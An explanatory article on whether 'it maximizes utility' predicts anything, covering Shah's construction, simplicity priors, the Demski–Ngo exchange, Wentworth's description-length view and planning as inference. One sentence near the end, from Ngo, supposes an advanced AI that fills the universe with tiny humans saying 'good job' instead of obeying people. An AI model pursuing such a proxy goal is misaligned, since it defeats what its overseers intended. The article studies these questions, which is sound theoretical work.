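# Simplicity priors on utility functions: when "it maximizes utility" becomes a prediction

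## Why "it maximizes utility" predicts nothing without a restriction

A simplicity prior on utility functions is a rule for judging what an agent is after. Of all the utility functions that could account for the agent's behavior, it gives the most weight to those with short descriptions. Writers in decision theory and AI safety often describe a capable agent as one that maximizes expected utility, then draw conclusions about what it will do. In the usual definition, given in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent puts a value on each possible outcome, estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest average value. For any behavior, some utility function makes exactly that behavior the best available, so saying that an agent maximizes utility rules nothing out unless we limit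 which utility functions count.

### Histories, policies, utilities and rewards

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation, then the agent takes an action. A history is the full record of these observations and actions up to a given time, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) writes as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. For example, a robot in a building might have the history "closed door, push, corridor, roll forward".

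A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. For example, a policy could be "push if the camera shows a closed door, otherwise roll forward." A policy may be deterministic, with one action for each history, or stochastic, with probabilities over several actions.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole history. For example, it could assign 1 to every history in which a robot reaches its charger within ten steps and 0 to all others. A reward function is narrower because it assigns a number to a single state or step, and the numbers add up over time. For example, the robot could get one point for each minute at the charger.

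Reward functions usually come as part of a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a very small example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Each action moves the agent to the state with the same number. The starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the discount factor is one half. If the action may depend only on the current state, there are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, always stay, and always switch.

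### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a short construction to attack an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's argument, which *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes, is that strong optimization should remove any inconsistency in an agent's choices that humans could spot in advance, so that a powerful agent will look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. Shah did not deny the conclusion. He showed how little it amounts to:

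1. Take any deterministic policy, and suppose that you can look up its action after every history h.
2. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.
3. Add up U over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any step can yield.
4. An agent that departs from the policy earns 0 at the step where it departs, and so ends with a lower total.

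The policy therefore maximizes U. U is the policy's trivial utility function, and every policy has one, because no step depended on what the policy was. A robot that twitches on the floor forever maximizes its trivial utility function, and so does one that always picks the option labeled "A". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his case to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The critic believes that Shah overlooked an important link between the two, but still calls the argument "technically sound".

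A commenter on Shah's argument found a gap in step 4. The step can fail when the environment has terminal states, after which nothing more happens and no more points accrue. Suppose a game can last 100 steps but has an exit. The policy takes the exit at step 3 and collects 3 points, but it would play on to the end if it ever missed the exit. An agent that refuses the exit loses the point for step 3, then follows the policy for the other 97 steps and finishes with 99 points. The policy is therefore not optimal for the utility function built from it. Giving 0 points forever after the first deviation fixes this, because the deviating agent then gets only 2 points and the policy gets 3.

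Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already used a version that needs no correction. To show that a reward function exists for any behavior a user might want from an AI system, they took the set H of all histories that count as good behavior and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far was in H. If H contains only the histories that a given policy can produce, a single action the policy would never take puts the agent's history outside H permanently.

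Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. Their reward is 0 for any action that the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other. An agent that follows the policy therefore totals 0, the highest total possible over any length of time. In the two-state example, if the policy is "always switch", switching earns 0 and staying earns −1. An agent that always stays totals −(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = −2, and the policies "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" total −1.5 on average. "Always switch" is the only optimum, and the same method could make any of the other three policies the only optimum instead. The method is less effective for stochastic policies. If a policy has some chance of taking every action in every state, all rewards are 0 and all policies tie.

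Even in this tiny world, though, some rankings of the four policies fit no reward function. Skalse and colleagues looked at the strict rankings, those without ties. Twelve of them place "always go to 0" below "always go to 1", and reward functions can produce only six of the twelve. Someone who knew how an agent ranked all four policies might therefore find that no reward function fits. But an observer of behavior sees at most the agent's top-ranked policy, and any of the four can rank highest under some reward function.

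### Counting policies in a small world

A slightly larger example makes it possible to measure the emptiness. An agent presses a left or a right button three times, and between presses it sees a fair coin land heads or tails. Before the first press it has seen nothing, which makes one decision point. Before the second it has seen one toss, which makes two, and before the third it has seen two tosses, which makes four. That is 7 decision points with two options at each, or 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. (If the history also includes the agent's own presses, as in Leike and colleagues, the table grows to 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries. The extra entries only cover what to do after presses that the policy would never have made, so the number of policies that differ in actual behavior is still 128.)

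Three presses and two tosses allow 32 complete histories. A given policy can produce only four of them, one for each pair of toss outcomes. If we assign utility 1 to those four and 0 to the other 28, the policy has an expected utility of 1. Any other policy presses a different button at one or more of the seven decision points, and gets utility 0 whenever it reaches such a point. Each point is reached with probability at least ¼, so the other policy's expected utility is at most ¾. So each of the 128 policies is the unique optimum of some utility function.

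A hypothesis has more predictive content the more it concentrates probability on some behaviors. "The agent always presses the same button" puts all the probability on two of the 128 policies. "The agent maximizes some utility function" excludes no policy, so if we spread our credence evenly, each gets 1/128. Observing one complete run fixes the agent's behavior at three decision points and leaves 16 candidate policies. At each of the four points the run did not visit, eight of the candidates press left and eight press right, so we still can't predict what the agent would do if the coin fell differently.

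Spreading credence over utility functions instead of policies gives the same result if the utilities of the 32 histories are drawn independently from a single continuous distribution. Swapping the left and right buttons at any decision point leaves the distribution of utilities unchanged, so each policy still has a chance of exactly 1/128 of being the best.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave open

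The usual ground for treating a rational agent as a utility maximizer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

- completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent;
- transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C;
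- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If preferences satisfy all four, a utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The axioms constrain how an agent handles risk. If history A has utility 1, history B has utility 0, and the agent finds history C exactly as good as a coin toss between them, then C must have utility ½, and the agent must use that value in every gamble that includes C. In the button example, 32 utilities determine the agent's preference between any two of infinitely many lotteries. But the axioms allow any values for these utilities, and the values determine which buttons the agent presses.

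It is also hard to detect a violation from behavior when outcomes are whole histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler may assign a high utility to the history that contains this round trip, so spending $150 to end up back at the start can maximize utility even though the preferences seem circular. Only one whole history ever takes place, so nobody can offer the traveler the same choice twice and catch a contradiction.

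The same essay raises two difficulties for the obvious reply, which is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a moment. First, some ordinary goals do not fit this restriction. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that happened. Second, the traveler who returns to San Francisco is older and perhaps sunburned, so the starting state never quite recurs. The axioms do not determine whether such differences matter, so somebody has to decide that they don't before the two visits can count as one state.

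With such a decision in place, utility maximization can rule out quite a lot. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, utility depends only on the final state, and the world is deterministic. A policy that always stays put, although it could reach any other state at every step, is optimal from a given starting state only if that state is at least as good as all the others. It is therefore optimal from every starting state only if all final states have equal utility. The result fails if rewards at earlier steps are free to vary, since they can then be chosen to reward whatever the agent does. The post calls the usual "anything maximizes something" objection a misunderstanding, because coherence always concerns utility over some specific things. That seems right, but it also supports the point at issue, because the content comes from the choice of those things.

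AI Impacts accepts that coherence is consistent with any behavior, but argues that where an agent's preferences come from can still make some behavior more likely. A creature that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, and then removes the inconsistency, is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some peculiar sequence of trades. This is plausible, but it also restricts the utility functions, in this case to those near the agent's starting point.

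### Description length and the simplicity prior

Another restriction is based on description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, or K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The value depends on the choice of machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

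A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis with a description of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit hypothesis gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit hypothesis 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one starts out 1,024 times as probable. Evidence can reverse this. Suppose the 20-bit hypothesis predicts each of an agent's button presses with certainty, while the 10-bit hypothesis gives each press a probability of 1/2. Each correct prediction then doubles the odds in favor of the longer hypothesis. The two are equally probable after ten presses, and the longer one is 1,024 times as probable after twenty.

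Such a prior gives the trivial utility function a low probability for most policies, because the function contains the whole policy. Its program needs the policy's table and a few lines that compare actions with the table's entries. With 30 button presses instead of three, the table has more than a billion decision points, and most policies of that size have no description much shorter than a billion bits. Their trivial utility functions cannot be much shorter either, since anyone who has the function can read the policy off it. The policy "always press left" has a short description, so its trivial utility function is short too. The function that assigns 0 to every history may be the shortest of all, but every policy maximizes it, so a separate rule has to exclude it.

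The proposal is to weight utility functions by a simplicity prior, so that "this agent maximizes utility" means the agent probably maximizes a short utility function. If short utility functions heavily favor some policies over others, the statement becomes a prediction, and the agent's behavior can be evidence against it. Shah himself expected an explicitly represented utility function to be relatively simple and to lead to goal-directed behavior most of the time.

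## The case that simple utility functions restore the prediction

The clearest statement of the proposal is a comment attributed to Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this*. That essay questions whether utility functions describe real agents well, and whether an agent must be making a mistake if someone can "Dutch book" it, which means leading it through a series of trades that loses it money and leaves it where it began. Demski accepted that utility theory excludes no policy when utility depends on whole histories. But he argued that assuming an agent's beliefs and utility function are simple gives a very different probability distribution over its actions than assuming its policy is simple. His answer to the complaint that "it maximizes utility" does not constrain expectations is to "use a simplicity prior".

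On this reading, utility theory makes the empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain what highly capable agents do, and that simple policies alone will not. Demski's example is people. Suppose a colleague takes the 8:10 train every morning, and one day the drivers go on strike. From her habits alone, we would predict that she will be on the platform at 8:10. If we think she wants to be at work by nine and knows about the strike, we expect her to take the bus. Demski expects simple goals and beliefs to predict behavior better than simple policies when people face something unusual and have time to think. He reasons that people describe each other in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, and probably wouldn't if habits and norms were enough to predict behavior. This is some evidence about people, though we might also talk about goals for other reasons,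 such as deciding whom to blame.

Demski did not claim to have an argument about capable agents in general. He thought the usual coherence arguments certainly don't provide one, and he was unsure whether anyone could rebuild them with simplicity assumptions throughout. He was more confident that the simplicity assumption is an important part of what the two sides disagree about.

### A maze with a moved wall

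Suppose we watch an agent walk through a 10-by-10 maze from many different starting cells. In each cell it can go north, east, south or west. A table with one direction per cell needs 2 bits for each of the 100 cells, or 200 bits in total, so there are 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible tables. The goal "get to this cell by the shortest route" needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to name the cell, plus a planner, which is a rule that turns a goal into a policy. Here the planner is a fixed route-finding program that also settles ties between equally short routes. Given the map and the planner, only 100 of the possible tables are compatible with a goal of this kind, one for each target cell.

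Suppose the agent has always ended up in the northeast corner, and has always gone east from cell A. The table and the goal both fit everything we have seen. Now we block the east side of A and open its north side, so that the shortest route to the corner goes north. The table's entry for A is still "east", so the table predicts that the agent will push against the new wall. The goal predicts that it will go north, so a single step can distinguish the two hypotheses.

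If the agent goes north, we could correct the table, but the correction takes extra bits. Suppose the change affects the best direction in 12 cells. Specifying which 12 takes about 50 bits, and choosing among the three other directions for each takes another 19. The goal needs no correction. We do need the new map, but it describes the maze, which we can see.

The agent's beliefs also matter, which is why Demski's assumption includes them. An agent that did not know about the new wall would go east, run into it, and then turn north. An agent that pushed against the wall all day might still want to reach the corner if it believed the wall was about to collapse, but then we would have to add that belief to the description, which would take more bits.

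The comparison so far has left out the length of the planner. A route-finding program of 300 bytes takes 2,400 bits, twelve times the length of the whole table. With the planner included, the goal becomes the shorter description only when the maze reaches about 35 by 35 cells, where the table takes 2,450 bits. The goal can also be shorter for small mazes if enough of them share one planner. Twenty mazes of 10 by 10 cells need 4,000 bits of tables, but one planner and twenty target cells need only about 2,530.

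### Reasons to expect simple utility functions

Shah expects an explicitly represented utility function to be relatively simple. This gives some support to Demski's empirical claim, since an agent that calculates with a utility function has to store it somewhere. The argument applies only to agents that contain such a function, not to every agent that an observer can describe with one.

A utility function can also be explicit without being simple. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that ranks all possible courses of events by its utility function and carries out the best plan. AIXI must start with a function that can assign a consistent value to any state of the world. The essay argues that building in such a function is extremely difficult or impossible for complex goals in the external world, which include almost everything people are likely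 to want. If the agent learns the function instead, the result might be a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up to 16 billion bits to write down. It is explicit and much shorter than a table of what to do after every history, but it is still a long utility function.

A co-author on the paper by Leike, Krueger and colleagues replied differently to Shah, arguing that an effectively random policy can only exist as a lookup table, which would be larger than the universe. An agent that makes 300 decisions and sees one coin toss between each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ decision points, while estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe are around 10⁸⁰. So the agents we can build must have policies with much shorter descriptions than most policies have. Shah answered that someone could still build the twitching robot. The lack of space for huge tables rules out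 complicated policies, but not simple policies that have no goal. The co-author also suggested that incoherent agents are harder to build, by analogy with a machine that understands mathematics except that it believes 2 + 2 = 5. Shah thought this was a reason to expect consistent beliefs, which is different from having a goal.

Ronny Fernandez, whose reply to Shah called the argument technically sound, asked when we should model something as a maximizer. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually better to ask what we would do to win. For the twitching robot, a model of the world and a utility function that rewards twitching add nothing to the prediction that it will twitch again. Fernandez therefore thinks a system seems goal-directed when treating it as a maximizer is our best way to predict it. He expects this to be true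 of most systems more intelligent than the observer, but left the argument for another post.

Shah objected that Fernandez's standard depends on what the observer knows. Many people without technical training have no better way to model a laptop than as pursuing some goal, and they are right not to worry that it will take over the world. The standard can avoid part of this problem by using the length of the shortest predictive program instead of the observer's convenience. But then the observer's ignorance no longer implies that a very intelligent system will count as goal-directed, so that claim still needs evidence.

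Another comment on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* defends a narrower claim. It compares minds like ours, and current neural networks, to a rocky mountain, and a utility maximizer to a flat plain. Where consistent incentives have worn the mountain smooth, we can treat the agent as approximately a utility maximizer, but we shouldn't expect the approximation to hold elsewhere. If this is right, the result of the experiment at cell A depends on the agent's past. An agent that had often dealt with moved walls would probably turn north, while one that had only known one maze might well keep pushing east.

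### How far apart the two priors can be

Demski's comment does not work out how different the two distributions are, but we can calculate a limit from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Let π be a policy and U_π its trivial utility function. Then

K(U_π) ≤ K(π) + c₁.

The constant c₁ is the length of the few lines of code that compare actions with the policy, and it is the same for every policy. A simplicity prior over utility functions can therefore reduce the weight of an aimless but simple policy, such as "always twitch", by at most a factor of 2^c₁.

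Other representations of preferences can have the same problem. The essay that Demski was commenting on suggests that preferences might be more like gradients, so that in any given situation the agent prefers to move in some directions rather than others. A commenter pointed out that the gradient can point toward whatever the policy does. That translation also adds only a constant number of bits, so a simplicity prior over gradients would not exclude the twitching robot either.

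The other limit concerns policies that do pursue a goal. Let π* be the policy that a planner P produces for the utility function U in the environment E. Then

K(π*) ≤ K(U) + K(P) + K(E) + c₂.

The program on the right runs the planner on the utility function and the environment, and outputs the policy. (If the agent is wrong about its environment, E should stand for what it believes.) A simplicity prior over policies therefore already gives weight to goal-directed policies, as long as it measures the length of programs. In the maze example, "take the shortest route to the northeast corner" is a short description of a policy. The 200 bits were the length of a policy written as a table, which a simplicity prior over policies does not require.

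We can put the two limits together. Write L(π) for the length of the shortest utility function from which the planner produces π, and suppose that the planner does return π when we give it U_π. Then

K(π) − K(P) − K(E) − c₂ ≤ L(π) ≤ K(π) + c₁.

So a policy's shortest utility function is never much longer than the policy. Ignoring constants, it is shorter by at most the combined length of the planner and the environment. In the 10-by-10 maze, the planner takes 2,400 bits and the map takes up to 180, one for each place where a wall could separate two neighboring cells. The utility function can therefore be at most about 2,600 bits shorter than the shortest program for the same policy. If the policy has a complexity of a billion bits, its utility function must be nearly as complex.

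The saving could be much larger in the real world, because a description of the real environment might be extremely long. A machine that started with an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would have a long policy even if its goal were very short. But if the machine learned these facts through observation, its policy would be short, because it would only need to contain a learning program, a planner and a utility function.

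### What is left of the difference

These limits do not make Demski's two assumptions equivalent in practice. His prior effectively leaves the planner out of a goal's description length, and 2,400 bits is a lot when we have seen an agent make only a dozen choices. Suppose a habit and a goal are equally probable under his prior, and we then add the planner's 2,400 bits to the goal's description length. If each choice doubles the odds in favor of the goal, it takes 2,400 choices to make the two equally probable again. Someone predicting an unfamiliar agent from a few observations will therefore get very different answers from the two priors, because one of them uses a language with planning built in.

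Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short description of a policy may not help us predict what it does. Perfect play in chess has a short description: try every continuation the rules allow, and choose a move that leads to the best result the player can force. No computer could finish this calculation from the opening position, so we can't use the description to predict any moves. But if we know that a strong program is trying to win, we can predict that it will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves. This seems to be the best support for Demski's thesis, since it applies especially to capable agents. However, we need to know that the program is strong, and we can't infer that from a short utility function.

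Restricting what utility can depend on makes the largest difference. The first inequality works because U_π can refer to the agent's own actions. Suppose instead that utility depends only on the cell where the agent ends up, and that the function must stay the same when the walls move. Take an agent that always goes east. In the first maze, a wall stops it at cell B, which suggests that it wants to end up at B. We then add a wall further west, which stops it at cell A even though another route still leads to B. No single target cell fits both mazes. A function that values A and B equally, and above all other cells, does fit both, but each maze that stops the agent somewhere new adds another cell to the tie. If this continues until all cells are equally good, the utility function no longer predicts anything.

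Restricting utility to outcomes therefore handles the agent with a simple policy and no goal, which the simplicity prior could not do alone. The prior can then rank the remaining functions by simplicity. With 100 cells, marking an arbitrary set as good takes 100 bits, but picking out a single cell takes only 6.6.

The restriction also excludes some goals that people have, like the writer's wish for readers in every year of a thousand. Demski wanted utility theory to represent such preferences, including the utilitarian's concern for everyone's happiness. He suggested that utility could be a weighted sum of local values, found by moving a small window along the history and judging how good each part looks. If the window covers one time step, this gives an ordinary reward function. If it is the size of a person and moves through space and time, it can measure how well each person's life is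 going. Functions like this can be short because the same rule applies everywhere. But if the agent's own movements are visible through the window, the rule could be "1 for a twitch, 0 otherwise", and the twitching robot would again maximize a short utility function.

### Smoothness as an alternative

A contributor to the same debate suggested that the important restriction might be smoothness rather than shortness. Utility would depend on a few resources that persist over time, such as money, and small changes in a resource would change utility only slightly. Without such a condition, an agent could value having £1, £1.01 and £1.02 completely differently, and any choices it made would be consistent with some utility function over money as long as no amount came up twice.

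The contributor also gave an example that shows why smoothness can't be the whole answer. Suppose an agent has a fractional amount of money and cares only about the denominator in lowest terms, preferring larger ones. It is indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9, and prefers both to 3/4. This utility function is simple to describe but far from smooth. It would help us predict little in most situations involving money, but it would constrain the agent's choices if the only options were lotteries that multiplied its balance by various fractions.

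The contributor concluded that a class of utility functions can restrict behavior only if the agent's actions affect its expected utility under every function in the class. That condition depends on the available actions as much as on the functions. It explains why utility maximization seems informative in economics textbooks, where almost any choice a consumer makes changes her utility under any of the usual functions.

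Smoothness is also limited because it requires a notion of distance between outcomes. Amounts of money have one, but it is less clear how far apart two chess positions are. Description length works for both. But the denominator example suggests that a short utility function may be of little use for prediction if the agent's options have nothing to do with what the function measures.

### What ordinary talk of goals already predicts

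Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took the other side in the exchange with Demski, agreed that simple goals and world models should generalize better than simple policies. But he wanted to compare utility theory with the everyday understanding of goals and beliefs, which philosophers call folk theory. He thought Demski's point about people supported folk theory. We don't need a utility function to predict that an agent that wants to reach the corner will walk around a new wall.

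Research on the psychology of explanation gives Ngo some support. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support* that people judge explanations of behavior by how simple they are and by how well they make sense of the behavior, assuming the person is rational. If so, everyday thinking about goals already includes a preference for simplicity. But Demski's prior also combines simplicity and rationality, so he could reply that it states more exactly what people already do.

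Ngo also argued that folk theory is sometimes more accurate than utility theory. Utility theory makes deontological goals, such as never lying whatever the consequences, look very complicated, even though many people have them. Demski answered that deontological ethics labels actions as good or bad, so it really describes a policy. He did not think that goals are always the best way to describe realistic agents. He recommended starting with simple policies, using simple goals and beliefs where these work better, and ideally combining the two by modeling the agent as a learner that uses a world model to improve its policy.

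Whether Ngo is right about deontological goals depends on what utility is a function of. If utility can depend on whole histories, "1 if the agent never lies, 0 otherwise" is about as short as the rule itself. If it can depend only on outcomes that don't include the agent's actions, the rule is hard to express. This is a problem for Demski because restricting utility to such outcomes excludes the honest person along with the twitching robot.

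Demski's main defense of utility theory was that it is formal. If he thought "goals" were a better concept than "utility functions", he would try to formalize them, and he believed the result would essentially be utility theory. Ngo accepted that a formal theory may be worth developing before it is as good as our intuitions, but he did not think we should rely on it in the meantime. His example was behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior without reference to mental states. It was more formal than intuitive psychology but, in his view, less correct, though it later made useful contributions to reinforcement learning.

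Ngo most wanted to know what kind of goals an advanced AI system would have. It might really obey humans, or it might fill the universe with tiny humans who say "good job", and he was not sure that utility theory helps much in deciding between these. A simplicity prior would at least let us compare the lengths of the two goals' descriptions. But we would first have to write both in the same language, and the answer could depend on whether that language had a short expression for obedience.

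## Utility maximization rewritten as shortening descriptions

Demski's prior counts the bits needed to describe a utility function, whereas John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) counts the bits needed to describe the state of the world that an agent brings about. Wentworth showed that an agent that maximizes expected utility also makes that description as short as it can, provided we pick the right code. If this were a substantive fact about agents, "it maximizes utility" might have some predictive content even without a simplicity prior.

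### From utilities to a code

An efficient code gives short strings to common things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model M gives outcome x the probability P(x | M), the best code for that model spends −log₂ P(x | M) bits on x. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. (The lengths needn't be whole numbers, because a code can pack many outcomes together and spread the rounding over all of them.)

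Wentworth uses two models, M1 and M2. M1 gives the actual probabilities of outcomes, which depend on what the agent does. M2, which is deliberately inaccurate, determines the code used to describe those outcomes. For someone building a house, M2 would assign a high probability to a house being on the site, so a finished house has a short code and a pile of lumber has a long one. Turning the lumber into a house therefore reduces the number of bits needed to describe the site.

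To get M2 from a utility function u, write

u(x) = a log₂ P(x | M2) + b,

where a is any positive number. Solving for the probability gives P(x | M2) = 2^((u(x) − b)/a), which is positive whatever the utilities are. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so b has to be a log₂ Σ 2^(u(x)/a), with the sum running over all outcomes. Neither number affects the agent's choices, since adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks lotteries. Averaging over the outcomes of an action then gives

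expected code length = (b − expected utility) / a.

So the action with the highest expected utility always has the shortest expected description. Conversely, any M2 that gives every outcome nonzero probability defines a utility function, log₂ P(x | M2).

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and let a = 1. Raising two to each utility gives 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, so M2 gives the outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Their codes take about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. An action that leads to the outcomes with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an expected utility of 1.5 and an expected code length of 1.31 bits. Another action, with probabilities (0.8, 0, 0.2), has an expected utility of 1.6 and an expected code length of 1.21 bits. The second action's expected utility is 0.1 higher and its expected code length is 0.1 bits shorter, so the two quantities add up to 2.81 for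 both actions, which is the value of b.

### Splitting the code length in two

The expected code length is the sum of two quantities:

- the entropy of the outcome, H = −Σ P(x | M1) log₂ P(x | M1), which is the number of bits we would need with the best code for the true probabilities;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence from M2, D = Σ P(x | M1) log₂ [P(x | M1) / P(x | M2)], which is the number of extra bits we need because we built the code for M2 instead.

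Wentworth concludes that maximizing expected utility means making the world more predictable and making it look like M2. Neither the entropy nor the divergence can be negative, and the divergence is zero only if the two models agree. The table gives both for the two actions above, for an action that makes the best outcome certain, and for one whose outcomes have exactly the probabilities in M2.

| Probabilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility | Code length | Entropy | Divergence |
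|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 1.60 | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |

In this table, actions with higher expected utility have larger divergences from M2, and the action that matches M2 perfectly has the lowest expected utility of the four. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argued that an agent able to bring about any distribution would make its favorite outcome certain, so it would never have to balance the two terms. Wentworth agreed that there was nothing to balance, but replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent makes certain.

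If the agent can't change the entropy, it can only increase expected utility by reducing the divergence, which means making the world resemble M2. Wentworth pointed out that we can always arrange this by describing the world differently. Suppose the first action settles the outcome by tossing a fair coin, and the second by spinning a wheel that comes up "best" 80% of the time and "worst" 20%. If we run both the coin and the wheel whichever action the agent takes, and include both results in the description, the entropy is 1.72 bits for either action. If M2 treats the four combinations of coin and wheel as equally likely, every description gets 2 bits longer. The divergence is then 1.59 bits for the first action and 1.49 for the second, so the second action now also has the lower divergence.

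This is valid, and a commenter, Edouard Harris, worked out a general version that Wentworth confirmed. But the second action had the larger divergence before we added the coin and the wheel and has the smaller one afterwards, so how closely the world resembles M2 depends on what we include in the description.

### Planning as inference

An older line of work minimizes the divergence without redescribing the world first, and its agents behave differently from expected utility maximizers. In planning as inference, we find a plan by treating success as something we have already observed and working out which actions probably led to it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Attias in 2003 and by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out a standard version:

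1. Start with a model of how each state and action lead to the next state.
2. Give every time step an "optimality variable" that is either 1 or 0. Its probability of being 1 is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (Rewards must not be above zero, or this would exceed 1. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures that.)
3. Suppose that the variable was 1 at every step, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

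The posterior probability of a trajectory is proportional to the probability that the environment would produce it, given its actions, times the exponential of its total reward. If the environment is deterministic, the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their reward decreases.

Suppose three actions lead with certainty to our three outcomes. Subtracting the largest utility gives rewards of 0, −1 and −2. If we use powers of 2 instead of e, the posterior probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as in M2. An agent that samples its action from this posterior takes the best action only 57% of the time, while an expected utility maximizer always takes it.

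Levine explains the difference. Fitting a policy to the posterior minimizes the divergence between the trajectories the policy produces and those in the posterior. In a deterministic environment, this is the same as maximizing expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. We can see the same thing by rearranging the equations for the three outcomes. The divergence is the expected code length minus the entropy, so minimizing it means maximizing

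expected utility + a × entropy.

The scale a affects the choices of an agent that minimizes divergence, although it made no difference to the expected utility maximizer. The first action in the table has 0.1 less expected utility than the second but 0.28 bits more entropy, so of these two, the agent picks the first if a is above about 0.36 and the second if a is below that. As a approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the agent behaves like an ordinary maximizer.

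In random environments, conditioning on success creates another problem: it makes good luck look more likely than it is, as if the agent could influence the odds. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −3, while a gamble has a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −10. The gamble's expected reward is −9, much worse than the safe action's. But the probability of optimality is exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 for the safe action and slightly over 0.1 for the gamble. If the actions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior gives the gamble a probability of 67%. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary. The agent then takes the safe action 99.75% of the time. The remaining 0.25% comes from the entropy term, which now covers the agent's actions but not the environment's randomness.

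Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) show in *What type of inference is planning?* that inference can give us ordinary planning without the extra term. They write each kind of inference as the sum of a term that contains the rewards, which is the same for all of them, and an entropy term, which differs. Ordinary marginal inference, which sums over all possible trajectories, includes the entropy of the actions in each state. Planning leaves it out, and one limiting case of their formula gives exactly the highest expected reward. They also found that the kinds of inference people had been using for planning were adequate only in environments with little randomness. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) and *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) both rewrite the result as a correction to standard inference that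 removes the action entropy. So we can describe expected reward maximization as inference, but only if we choose the entropy term for that purpose.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects instead that setting the probability of optimality by the exponential of the reward ignores the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. Agents built this way can do badly even in simple environments if success requires long exploration. The criticism doesn't affect Wentworth's equation, which takes the outcome probabilities as given.

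### What the entropy term predicts

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares the two goals directly. Both goals use a "desire distribution", which plays the role of M2. An agent with an "evidence objective" maximizes the average log probability of its observations under this distribution, as Wentworth's agent does. An agent with a "divergence objective" tries to make its future observations match the whole distribution.

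In one simulation, the desire distribution had two peaks, at 1 and 4, and the agent could shape a distribution over its own future. Under the evidence objective, the agent put all the probability into one very narrow peak at the most desired value, while under the divergence objective it reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two objectives coincide only if the desire distribution has a single sharp peak.

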